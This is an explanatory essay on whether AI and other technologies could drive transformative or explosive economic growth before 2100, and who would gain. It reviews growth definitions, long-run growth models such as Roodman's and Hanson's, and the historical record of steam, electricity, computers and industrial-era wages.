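# Whether technology will transform the world economy this century, and who would gain

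## What "transformative" means and how growth is measured

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Before 1700, it took hundreds of years to double, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether new technology could bring another speed-up on that scale before 2100. Such an event is usually called transformative change, meaning a change in the world economy and society comparable in size to the agricultural revolution, when people took up settled farming, or the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much of the work once done by hand.

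Some mainstream economists now take the possibility seriously. In July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement titled *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, though the word "could" does not commit any signatory to a probability. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

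Who would gain from a change is a separate question from how likely or how large it is. A likely change can benefit few people, while fusion power, which may have poor odds of arriving in time, would lower costs for most people who buy electricity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which a large rise in output does not raise total pay. In that scenario, United States output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, falls from 60% to 45%. Set output without AI at 100 and assume that workers would have kept their 60. With AI they get 45% of 132, or 59.4, so total pay is 1% lower, while the owners' income is about four-fifths higher.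 The paper does not estimate how likely any of this is.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, the global counterpart of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). It equals world population times average income, so it can double because population doubles, because average income doubles, or because both grow by smaller amounts. If GWP grows at a steady annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

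| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size in 2100, starting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times | 9 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 times | 30 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | about 1,200 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | about 270 million times |

The figure in the last cell is absurd, and is included as a warning. When someone claims that growth will reach 30%, the number of years it lasts matters as much as the rate. Ten years of it would multiply output by 14.

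The 4.7% row deserves more attention because income per person doubles in 15 years at that annual growth rate. (With population growing by 1% a year, total output would have to grow by about 5.8%.) A 4.7% rate is well above what the world as a whole is used to, but far below 30%. Someone who cares mainly about living standards would notice an enormous change long before growth reached the more dramatic thresholds.

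A forecast that growth will continue at an ordinary rate is also a forecast of deep technical change, only slower. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay sceptical of sustained 30% growth, cites the historian Ian Morris on this point. Another century of 3.5% growth would make the economy about thirty times its present size, and Morris thinks the planet lacks the resources for thirty copies of today's economy.

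### Rival definitions

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions its standard form in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*. He meant the comparison literally. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers took it to mean the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. He added that the impact might be more or less locked in by a given date but not yet have happened. A forecast "by 2100" can therefore mean that the technology will exist by then or that its effects will have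 occurred, and forecasters do not always say which.

The historical comparison covers health, politics and war as well as output, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether a change qualifies. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) criticised four definitions then in use for the same problem and proposed a scale. They consider all transformative change practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. The scale ranks changes by how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare but not most of the economy, so they count as narrowly transformative. Electricity is one level higher, as a general-purpose technology, which comes into use across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Only the agricultural and industrial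 revolutions reach the top level, called radical transformation, which corresponds to Karnofsky's meaning.

Davidson, who was working for Open Philanthropy, wanted a definition he could test against growth data. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth of 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same threshold, while Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra set hers at roughly 20–30%. Davidson illustrated the number by imagining past changes happening ten times faster. Electrification of British and American factories and homes took from 1880 to 1950, but would have taken seven years at that speed. Getting from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to billions of smartphones would have taken four.

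The Industrial Revolution would not meet Davidson's threshold of 30% annual growth, since it raised world growth from a fraction of a percent to about 3%. The threshold is based on the ratio of that increase, and requires another tenfold jump from a higher starting point. It is clear but very demanding. A world economy growing at 10% a year would double every seven years and still fall short. Korinek and his co-authors call the effects of their extreme scenario transformative, though it puts American growth at about 15% in 2030, half of what Davidson requires.

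Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, use a yardstick from productivity statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP), as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) explains, puts capital as well as labour in the denominator. Textbooks write output as

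Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is TFP. Growth in A is whatever remains of output growth after subtracting α times the growth of capital and 1−α times the growth of labour. Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and capital's share is 40%. Then TFP grows by 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.2% a year.

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call AI transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. In the invented example, that means 3.6% to 6% a year. Once investment had caught up, so that capital again grew as fast as output, total output would grow by about 7% to 11% a year. This threshold is far lower than Davidson's, and an economy could meet it without growth that anyone would call explosive.

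The TFP test, though, could miss the growth that the most dramatic theories predict. Some inputs to production, such as machines but not human workers, are accumulable, meaning that people can make more of them by investing part of what the economy produces. Davidson illustrates the difference with laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who need them most would raise output, but by the tenth billion there would be hardly anybody left to use them. AI that could do whatever a worker does with a laptop would remove that limit, because more computers would then mean more workers too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the resulting growth rate near the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. But growth that comes from accumulating machines is growth in K. In the limiting case where capital does everything, capital and output could both grow by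 30% a year, which Davidson would call explosive, without any growth in TFP.

The opposite error is also possible. TFP is a residual, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that it combines new technology with better institutions and anything else that raises output from the same inputs. A rise in TFP therefore does not show what caused it.

Another approach defines transformative AI by what machines can do, regardless of economic outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines it as software that lets unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people, which would automate all labour "if implemented". Because the definition doesn't require implementation, machines could meet it for years while regulation, habit or a shortage of power stations kept output about where it was. AI that did most tasks, but not all, could also change the economy radically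 without meeting the definition.

### What GDP leaves out

All the growth thresholds depend on GDP statistics, which record what people pay for. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz on how these statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services. Someone who drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a solicitor still gets a will, but GDP is lower by the amount of the fee until they spend that money on something else. Korinek and Jones's model gives no value to using AI at home in this way, because such use falls largely outside GDP.

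Falling prices can also reduce an industry's contribution to measured growth. Statisticians work out real growth by weighting each industry's growth by its share of spending. If an industry takes 5% of spending and its output doubles, the total rises by 5%. If falling prices then shrink its share to 0.5%, the next doubling adds only 0.5%. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle expects AI to become fundamental and cheap, and then to stop driving growth for this reason. She cites William Nordhaus's history of lighting, in which the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours in the mid-19th century to under half a second in the late 20th. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%.

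Her figures are a good reason not to judge a technology by the size of its own industry, because an industry's share of the economy today is a poor measure of how much it increased output elsewhere. Most of the other 98% of the British economy could not run without electricity. The figures are therefore weaker evidence that AI will leave total output largely unchanged.

Some transformations would barely register in GDP, as happened with nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, a change GDP doesn't measure. GDP can also overstate gains in living standards. It counts investment as well as consumption, so an economy in which machines mainly built more machines would grow very fast even if nobody lived better. Davidson himself warns that explosive growth would not necessarily be a good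 outcome.

### Candidate technologies

AI is one of several technologies proposed as the cause of such a change, usually together with robotics, which would extend it to physical work. Biotechnology might lengthen healthy life or raise human abilities. Molecular manufacturing would use microscopic machines to build goods atom by atom. Brain emulation would run a detailed copy of a human brain as software. The usual list also includes cheap energy, from fusion or from very cheap solar power and storage.

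Most of the literature now focuses on AI, mainly because AI could make labor an input that firms can accumulate, as they do machines. Free electricity would directly give Britain a one-time saving of about 2% of GDP, with further gains only as people found new uses for it. Molecular manufacturing would make objects cheap but leave most services unchanged. Better biology might produce abler workers, but they would still take twenty years to grow up. None of these technologies would, by itself, let firms accumulate labor. Brain emulation would, but it is hard to tell apart from AI in an economic model.

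LessWrong's *Transformative AI* reproduces Karnofsky's fuller definition, which includes systems that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop another technology. If such systems came first, they might also develop the rest of the list, including fusion and molecular manufacturing.

There are also less principled reasons for the focus on AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned Davidson's work because it was already funding research on AI risk. The heads of AI companies, whose valuations depend on AI's prospects, speak of human-level systems within years. Much of the academic work starts by assuming very capable AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, for example, asked contributors to their 2025 conference to suspend disbelief and assume that extremely capable AI already existed. The number of papers on the subject is therefore poor evidence that AI will transform the economy.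 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also find no clear historical case of one technology producing a radical transformation alone, although they add that AI may be better thought of as a cluster of technologies.

### Whose gains are in dispute

The argument over who would gain covers workers, owners of capital, AI companies, consumers, countries, governments and citizens. For workers and owners, the disagreement is partly about timing. In standard long-run models, people can always build more machines, so the return on capital settles back to its usual level and the gains go to wages. Korinek and his co-authors stress that capital cannot expand so easily before 2030, so owners keep more of the gains. Restrepo, in the conference volume, describes a much bleaker long run in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people still do some work.

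Whether AI companies keep large profits depends on competition. Ever-larger models favour a few firms, while cheap and openly available models of nearly equal quality would pass the gains on to consumers. Athey and Morton, in the same volume, describe a "double harm" to countries that buy their AI from abroad, in which workers lose jobs while a foreign monopolist charges enough to reduce what everyone's income can buy. Governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages and would have to find it elsewhere if the labour share collapsed. AI might also make central control of an economy more workable than it has ever been, but this would hardly benefit citizens who have no say over it.

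These groups overlap. A clerk in a country that imports its AI might lose her job, pay less for legal advice, own a small share of the AI companies through her pension fund, and depend on a government whose income-tax receipts are falling.

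## What the long record of world growth suggests

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, uses a data series for world output that begins in 10,000 BCE. The first figure, about $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices, is a guess made by multiplying four million people by a subsistence income of $400. The series puts annual output at $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. On these numbers, output doubled about every 1,300 years before 1820 and every 30 years afterwards.

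Growth in the richest economies has followed a very different pattern. Economists usually take the United States as the frontier, meaning a country too far ahead to grow by copying others. Income per person there has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). That growth shows no sign of accelerating and may have slowed recently.

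Both records can be right, because they measure different things. World output includes population growth and the catching-up of poorer countries. But the two records lead to very different forecasts. If the American trend continues, income per person will still be growing by about 2% a year in 2100. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%, and extending that pattern gives 30% within decades. Davidson would rely more on the recent record for the near future, since its data are better, and give the long record more weight the further ahead he looks.

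### More people, more ideas

The oldest explanation of the acceleration starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Two farmers can both use the design of a plough, even though they can't both use the same plough at the same time. A larger population has more people who might improve the design, and everybody benefits when one of them does.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model on this mechanism. Suppose output is A × L^a, where A is technology, L is population and a is less than one because land is limited. Suppose also that before modern times any rise in income led to more surviving children, until income per person fell back to subsistence. Population then depends entirely on technology. If a is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. Suppose, too, that each person has the same small chance of improving technology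 by a given percentage. Technology then improves twice as fast when there are twice as many people, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), reports the results as an exponent, where one means growth is exactly proportional to size and zero means the two are unrelated. Kremer's estimates were 1.03 and 1.22, depending on the version of the model.

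Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found a similar pattern in 1960, using 2,000 years of population data. They extended the curve and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

### A series of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson described history as a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate, rather than a single curve. A new way of living starts as a tiny part of the old economy but grows faster, and eventually becomes most of the economy. If a new sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every 15 years while the rest hardly grows, it will match the rest in about a century. As its share rises, world growth speeds up, even though neither sector's growth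 rate changes.

Hanson's preferred version has three modes:

| Mode | Time to double | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. To estimate when the jump would come, Hanson assumed that industry would last for about as many doublings as earlier modes of growth. One way of counting gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and another gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

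The forecast depends on two past transitions, or three if one counts the earlier growth of animal brains, as Hanson does. That is very little evidence for estimating a typical jump. He also fitted his models to data ending in 1900. His preferred version then predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the 20th century, but it grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which adds four modes together, predicted 35-fold.

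The preferred version has been no more accurate since. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world has never seen. Hanson explained the gap by saying the shift to industry was only half finished, so doubling times should have kept falling from the roughly 15 years he observed, but in Roodman's data the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

### One accelerating curve

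Roodman wanted to know whether a single equation could describe the whole record, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as random bumps along the way. The core of his model is

g = s × Y^B

where Y is GWP, g is its growth rate, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is anything above zero, a larger economy grows faster.

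His preferred estimate, from data for 10,000 BCE to 2019, is B = 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, because 2^0.55 is 1.46, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6, and the total never exceeds about 63 years, however many more follow. The equation therefore makes output infinite by a definite date, which is 1 / (B × g₀) years away, where g₀ is today's growth rate.

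The equation's result is strange, but Roodman points out that it is a special case of standard growth models. If an economy doubles its workers, factories and skills, it doubles its output. If it doubles its technology too, output quadruples, and there is four times as much to invest in the next round. This spiral doesn't occur in textbook models because technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates whatever happens to output, which is hard to believe over ten thousand years.

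The full model adds random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions. Roodman used it to simulate 10,000 alternative histories, and actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of those simulations. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median path reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043.

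Raising or lowering the ancient figures by large amounts, and recent ones by very little, moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. The choice of data matters more. The median was 2060 with a million years of data and annual figures after 1950, and 2175 with population instead of GWP.

These ranges all assume that the equation is right, but Roodman found signs that it is wrong. He refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, then compared its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and it was above the 90th again in 1870 and 1913. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the Industrial Revolution had been an ordinary random shock. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts. If output were to become infinite in 2047, the formula above implies that growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5%,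 ignoring the shocks. Growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000.

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread and the economy needs energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that growth could use up, output in his simulation shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than textbook models imply, and that it could accelerate or crash. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047, and the evidence supports it better.

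### Why growth stopped speeding up

Kremer's mechanism depends on extra output leading to more people. This stopped happening in the industrial countries in the late 19th century, when families grew richer but had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. The economist Oded Galor attributes it to the rising value of education, which led parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. The rest of the world followed, and the global average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

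Davidson dates the break to about 1880 and uses it to explain both facts at the start of this section. Before then, more ideas led to more output, more people and still more ideas, so growth accelerated. Afterwards, population no longer rose with output. New ideas also became harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers would have made ever slower progress. But the number of researchers kept growing, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so growth was steady.

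This account fits the broad pattern well, though not every detail. World population growth kept rising until 1968, long after Davidson's date. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. Research can expand faster than the population if more people become researchers or more countries join in, but only for a while. Davidson therefore thinks growth may well slow this century as population growth does.

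If he is right, the 2047 date is much less credible, because Roodman's curve describes a feedback that stopped working around 1880. Growth would need a new feedback to accelerate again, and Davidson argues that it could become explosive if AI systems took the place of the missing people.

Even recent growth may not have been steady. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity is 100 now and rises by 1 a year, it will reach 174 by 2100, and its growth rate will have fallen below 0.6%. If it grew by a constant 1% a year, it would reach 209.

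The longer history complicates this apparent case for slow growth. In earlier work, Philippon found that the amount added each year jumped in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, objects that long-run growth is still faster than linear, and that the theory doesn't explain how often such jumps come or how large they are. It reports that Philippon suggests the chance of a jump is about 0.5% to 1% a year, which implies a 31% to 52% chance of at least one before 2100. His account doesn't establish that the next jump would be big enough to count as transformative.

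### How much the ancient data can bear

All three readings depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's series has similar problems. He filled the gaps in income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population, so his figures show the world getting slightly poorer per person during Europe's worst plague century, although historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

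Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but disputes that it had been speeding up for thousands of years beforehand. When he fitted Kremer's equation to population data up to 1700, the range for the exponent was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, meaning no acceleration. Archaeologists' population estimates based on counts of radiocarbon-dated remains also tend to show isolated surges in different regions. He thinks a single jump explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and few people could read. Industrial societies are so different that an ancient trend isn't needed to explain a lasting change in their growth rate.

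Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on an earlier draft, accepted much of the criticism of the data. He gave an example of how the case for accelerating growth can depend on one uncertain estimate. If population grew fivefold between year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for year 0 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the multiple for the earlier period falls to about 100. That is quite plausible, so the population figures would no longer be evidence that growth sped up.

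Still, Christiano thought that losing this evidence left the question open. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better. A gradual acceleration fits that period better than Hanson's separate modes do, and it uses fewer adjustable numbers. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also increased the population in those years, which he thinks may have been a fluke. He concluded that the two accounts were "at least comparably plausible".

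Much of Garfinkel's essay tests Kremer's claim that the growth rate was proportional to size. Roodman replied that any exponent above zero eventually leads to infinity, and his own estimate of the exponent is about half of Kremer's. He also denied that sudden jumps are a reason to expect calm, since Hanson believes in jumps and predicts the most extreme growth of all. But Roodman put significant weight on the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

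Garfinkel's criticism mainly weakens the projected dates, which depend on a regular pattern. It has much less effect on the observation that world growth has risen at least once, by a large factor, for reasons economists still argue about. Christiano's own summary of the historical evidence about another acceleration was "maybe, maybe not", and he thought even that was a big departure from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

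The steady growth since 1900 can also be stronger evidence than its length suggests. It covers only 1% of the years since 10,000 BCE, but about a third of all the doublings of output. If accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, as Hanson assumes, five doublings without one are real evidence against another soon, though the same period is too short to be much evidence when measured in years.

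### How long present growth could last

In his essay *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky argued that even today's growth rate cannot continue for many thousands of years. At 2% a year, the economy would be 10^86 times its present size after 10,000 years. Roodman mentions that number in passing as a possible count of the atoms in the universe. If that count is right, each atom would have to support an economy as large as today's world economy. At 3% a year, the economy would reach that size in about 6,700 years.

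One possible reply is that economic value depends on what people want, so it can grow without using up more physical material. Roodman raises this reply and calls it academic. It would have to hold for an economy that used hardly any material per unit of value, which is difficult to picture.

The argument rules out permanent growth of 2% or 3%. People who find explosive growth absurd because it would be abnormal are comparing it with a period that must itself be short by historical standards. But the argument doesn't show when that period will end, and growth of 3% until 2100 is arithmetically possible. If the end were equally likely to come in any of the next 10,000 years, the chance of its coming before 2100 would be about 0.7%, and a higher estimate would require other evidence.

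The argument also doesn't show whether growth will slow down or speed up. If productivity rises by a constant amount each year, as Jones and his co-authors find, the growth rate will fall gradually without any crisis. In the earlier example, where productivity starts at 100 and rises by 1 a year, it would reach only 101 times its starting level after 10,000 years. An acceleration would also end the present rate of growth, but the economy would reach the same limit much sooner. At 30% a year, it would be 10^86 times larger in about 750 years.

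## What steam, electricity and computers did to growth and incomes

The long-run figures are totals for the whole world, so they cannot show how much any single invention contributed. Economic historians have tried to measure this for steam, electricity and computers, the general-purpose technologies most often compared with AI. They have also studied who received the gains, but they disagree more about that.

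### How long each technology took

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, according to Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Britain still got as much power from water as from steam, and steam engines made up only about 1.5% of its capital.

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth by adding the effects of more power per worker and cheaper power. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910, and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income, so the extra power added 2.2% of 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Providing one horsepower for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, in constant prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use, this saving was worth 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over the forty years.

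Steam, including railways, added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, about 80 years after Watt's engine, and two-thirds of that came from railways. Output per worker was then growing by about 1% a year, so steam accounted for roughly a third of the growth. These estimates omit spillovers, which are gains in other activities that engine makers were not paid for. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. Spillovers may have been much larger later in the century, which would strengthen his finding that steam's main effect came late.

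Electricity was faster than steam, but it still spread slowly. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet by 1900 only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, takes these figures from the economic historian Paul David. David (1989) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics", adapting the economist Robert Solow's complaint about computers.

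Electricity's effect on productivity appeared after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing but by only 22% in the private economy as a whole.

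For computers, Crafts used estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Growth in American labour productivity rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–95 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. The contribution from computers, software and telecommunications equipment rose by 0.92 percentage points, from 0.87 to 1.79, which is slightly more than the whole increase in productivity growth. Productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

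| Technology | Starting date | Years of greatest measured effect | Delay | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's engine, 1769 | 1850–70 | about 80 years | 0.38 points a year on output per worker |
| Electricity, United States | Power stations, early 1880s | 1920s | about 40 years | TFP growth in manufacturing up from under 1% to over 5% a year |
| Computers, United States | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2001 | about 25 years | 1.79 points a year on output per hour |

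The apparent shortening of the delays depends on the starting dates chosen. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and businesses were buying computers in the early 1950s. Counting from those dates, the delay was about 140 years for steam and 45 for computers, compared with about 40 for electricity. Anyone who applies the pattern to AI has to decide whether AI began with the first research programmes of the 1950s or with the chatbots of the 2020s.

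Crafts doubts that computers were slow to raise growth. They added 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90, the period when Solow complained that they weren't showing up in the productivity statistics. That was more than steam ever added. The way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality inflates the comparison, but Crafts estimates that this accounts for less than 0.2 points. He suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers.

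He also warns that such figures show only where growth came from. They do not show how much slower it would have been without computers, because firms would have invested some of the money in other things.

None of these technologies brought the world close to explosive growth. If AI added 0.92 percentage points to annual growth, as computers did for a time, and kept doing so until 2100, output per worker would end up about twice as high as it would otherwise have been, even though growth would be only about 2.5% a year.

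### Why the delays were so long

Steam engines spread slowly, partly because early ones were inefficient. Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that an early 20th-century engine could do with 2. Most of the improvement came from higher steam pressure, which required better boilers. Textile mills could not use high-pressure engines profitably until the 1840s, and until then water power was often cheaper. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

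Electric motors worked well long before they made much difference. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made their history the standard explanation for slow gains from computers. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned heavy shafts along the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors usually kept this layout and used each motor to turn a section of shafting for a group of machines. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

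The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then remove the shafts and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and stop one department for changes without stopping the rest. This required a new factory, and David and Wright note that replacing one that still worked was seldom profitable. Many firms waited until the 1920s, when electricity from large regional power stations had become cheap and investment was booming. Electricity's share of power in American manufacturing rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

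Changes in the workforce mattered too. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired. They wanted people who could learn a series of routines and would stay in the job, because one unreliable worker could disrupt a whole line of connected machines. American high schools had recently begun to turn out large numbers of suitable recruits.

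Britain electrified its factories quickly but gained much less from it than the United States did. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–37, a far smaller acceleration than the American one. David and Wright put part of the difference down to schooling and management, since Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of skills, because the two countries differed in many other ways in those years, including Britain's overvalued pound and lost export markets.

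### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

British workers waited a long time for their share of the gains. On the series preferred in *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class at the end of it. Had wages kept up with output, they would have been 30% higher in 1840. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Workers eventually got most of the gain, though hardly anyone who was working in 1780 lived to see it. By 1900 output per worker was about 2.8 times its 1780 level and the real wage about 2.5 times.

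Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% in the middle of the 19th, while the shares of workers and landowners fell. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and its end by the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other. He puts it at about 0.2, which is very low. Most industries had few machines that could replace workers, and every new urban job also needed housing and streets. New techniques had the same effect as adding workers, so they increased the need for capital. Capital became scarce and its owners earned more. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and invested the money. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital to end the scarcity, and from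 then on wages rose with productivity.

He tested this with a model of the economy fitted using the division of income in 1770 and 1860. The model reproduced the timing of the changes in between, which he had not built in. This is decent evidence for the mechanism if the wage and output figures are right.

Several historians think Allen's figures for wages and output are wrong or should be interpreted differently. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in Allen's series, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of people hired by the year, since nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. They conclude that estimates based on daily wages understate workers' incomes during the Industrial Revolution. But if people earned more because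 they worked more days, some of the gain was payment for lost leisure.

Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages bought little more than before, yet finds that labour's share of income hardly changed. These can both be true if what workers bought, such as food, rose in price compared with what they made. Measured against the price of their products, wages grew about as fast as productivity. Productivity gains were also smaller than is usually assumed. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020), from a think tank sympathetic to new technology, cites Crafts's figures showing that output per worker rose by 16% and wages by 12% from 1770 to 1820.

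Historians broadly agree that living standards rose slowly, but disagree about whether capitalists took the gains that workers didn't get. Wages also don't measure living conditions. The Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work?* reports that life expectancy at birth in the 1860s was 33 years in large English towns and 46.5 in the countryside.

### Whether bargaining power decided it

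Averages also don't show what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how spinning machines at first helped cotton weavers, because yarn became cheap and demand for weaving grew. Then factory owners installed power looms, and the pay of hand weavers working at home collapsed. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery would benefit workers as well as owners, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026).

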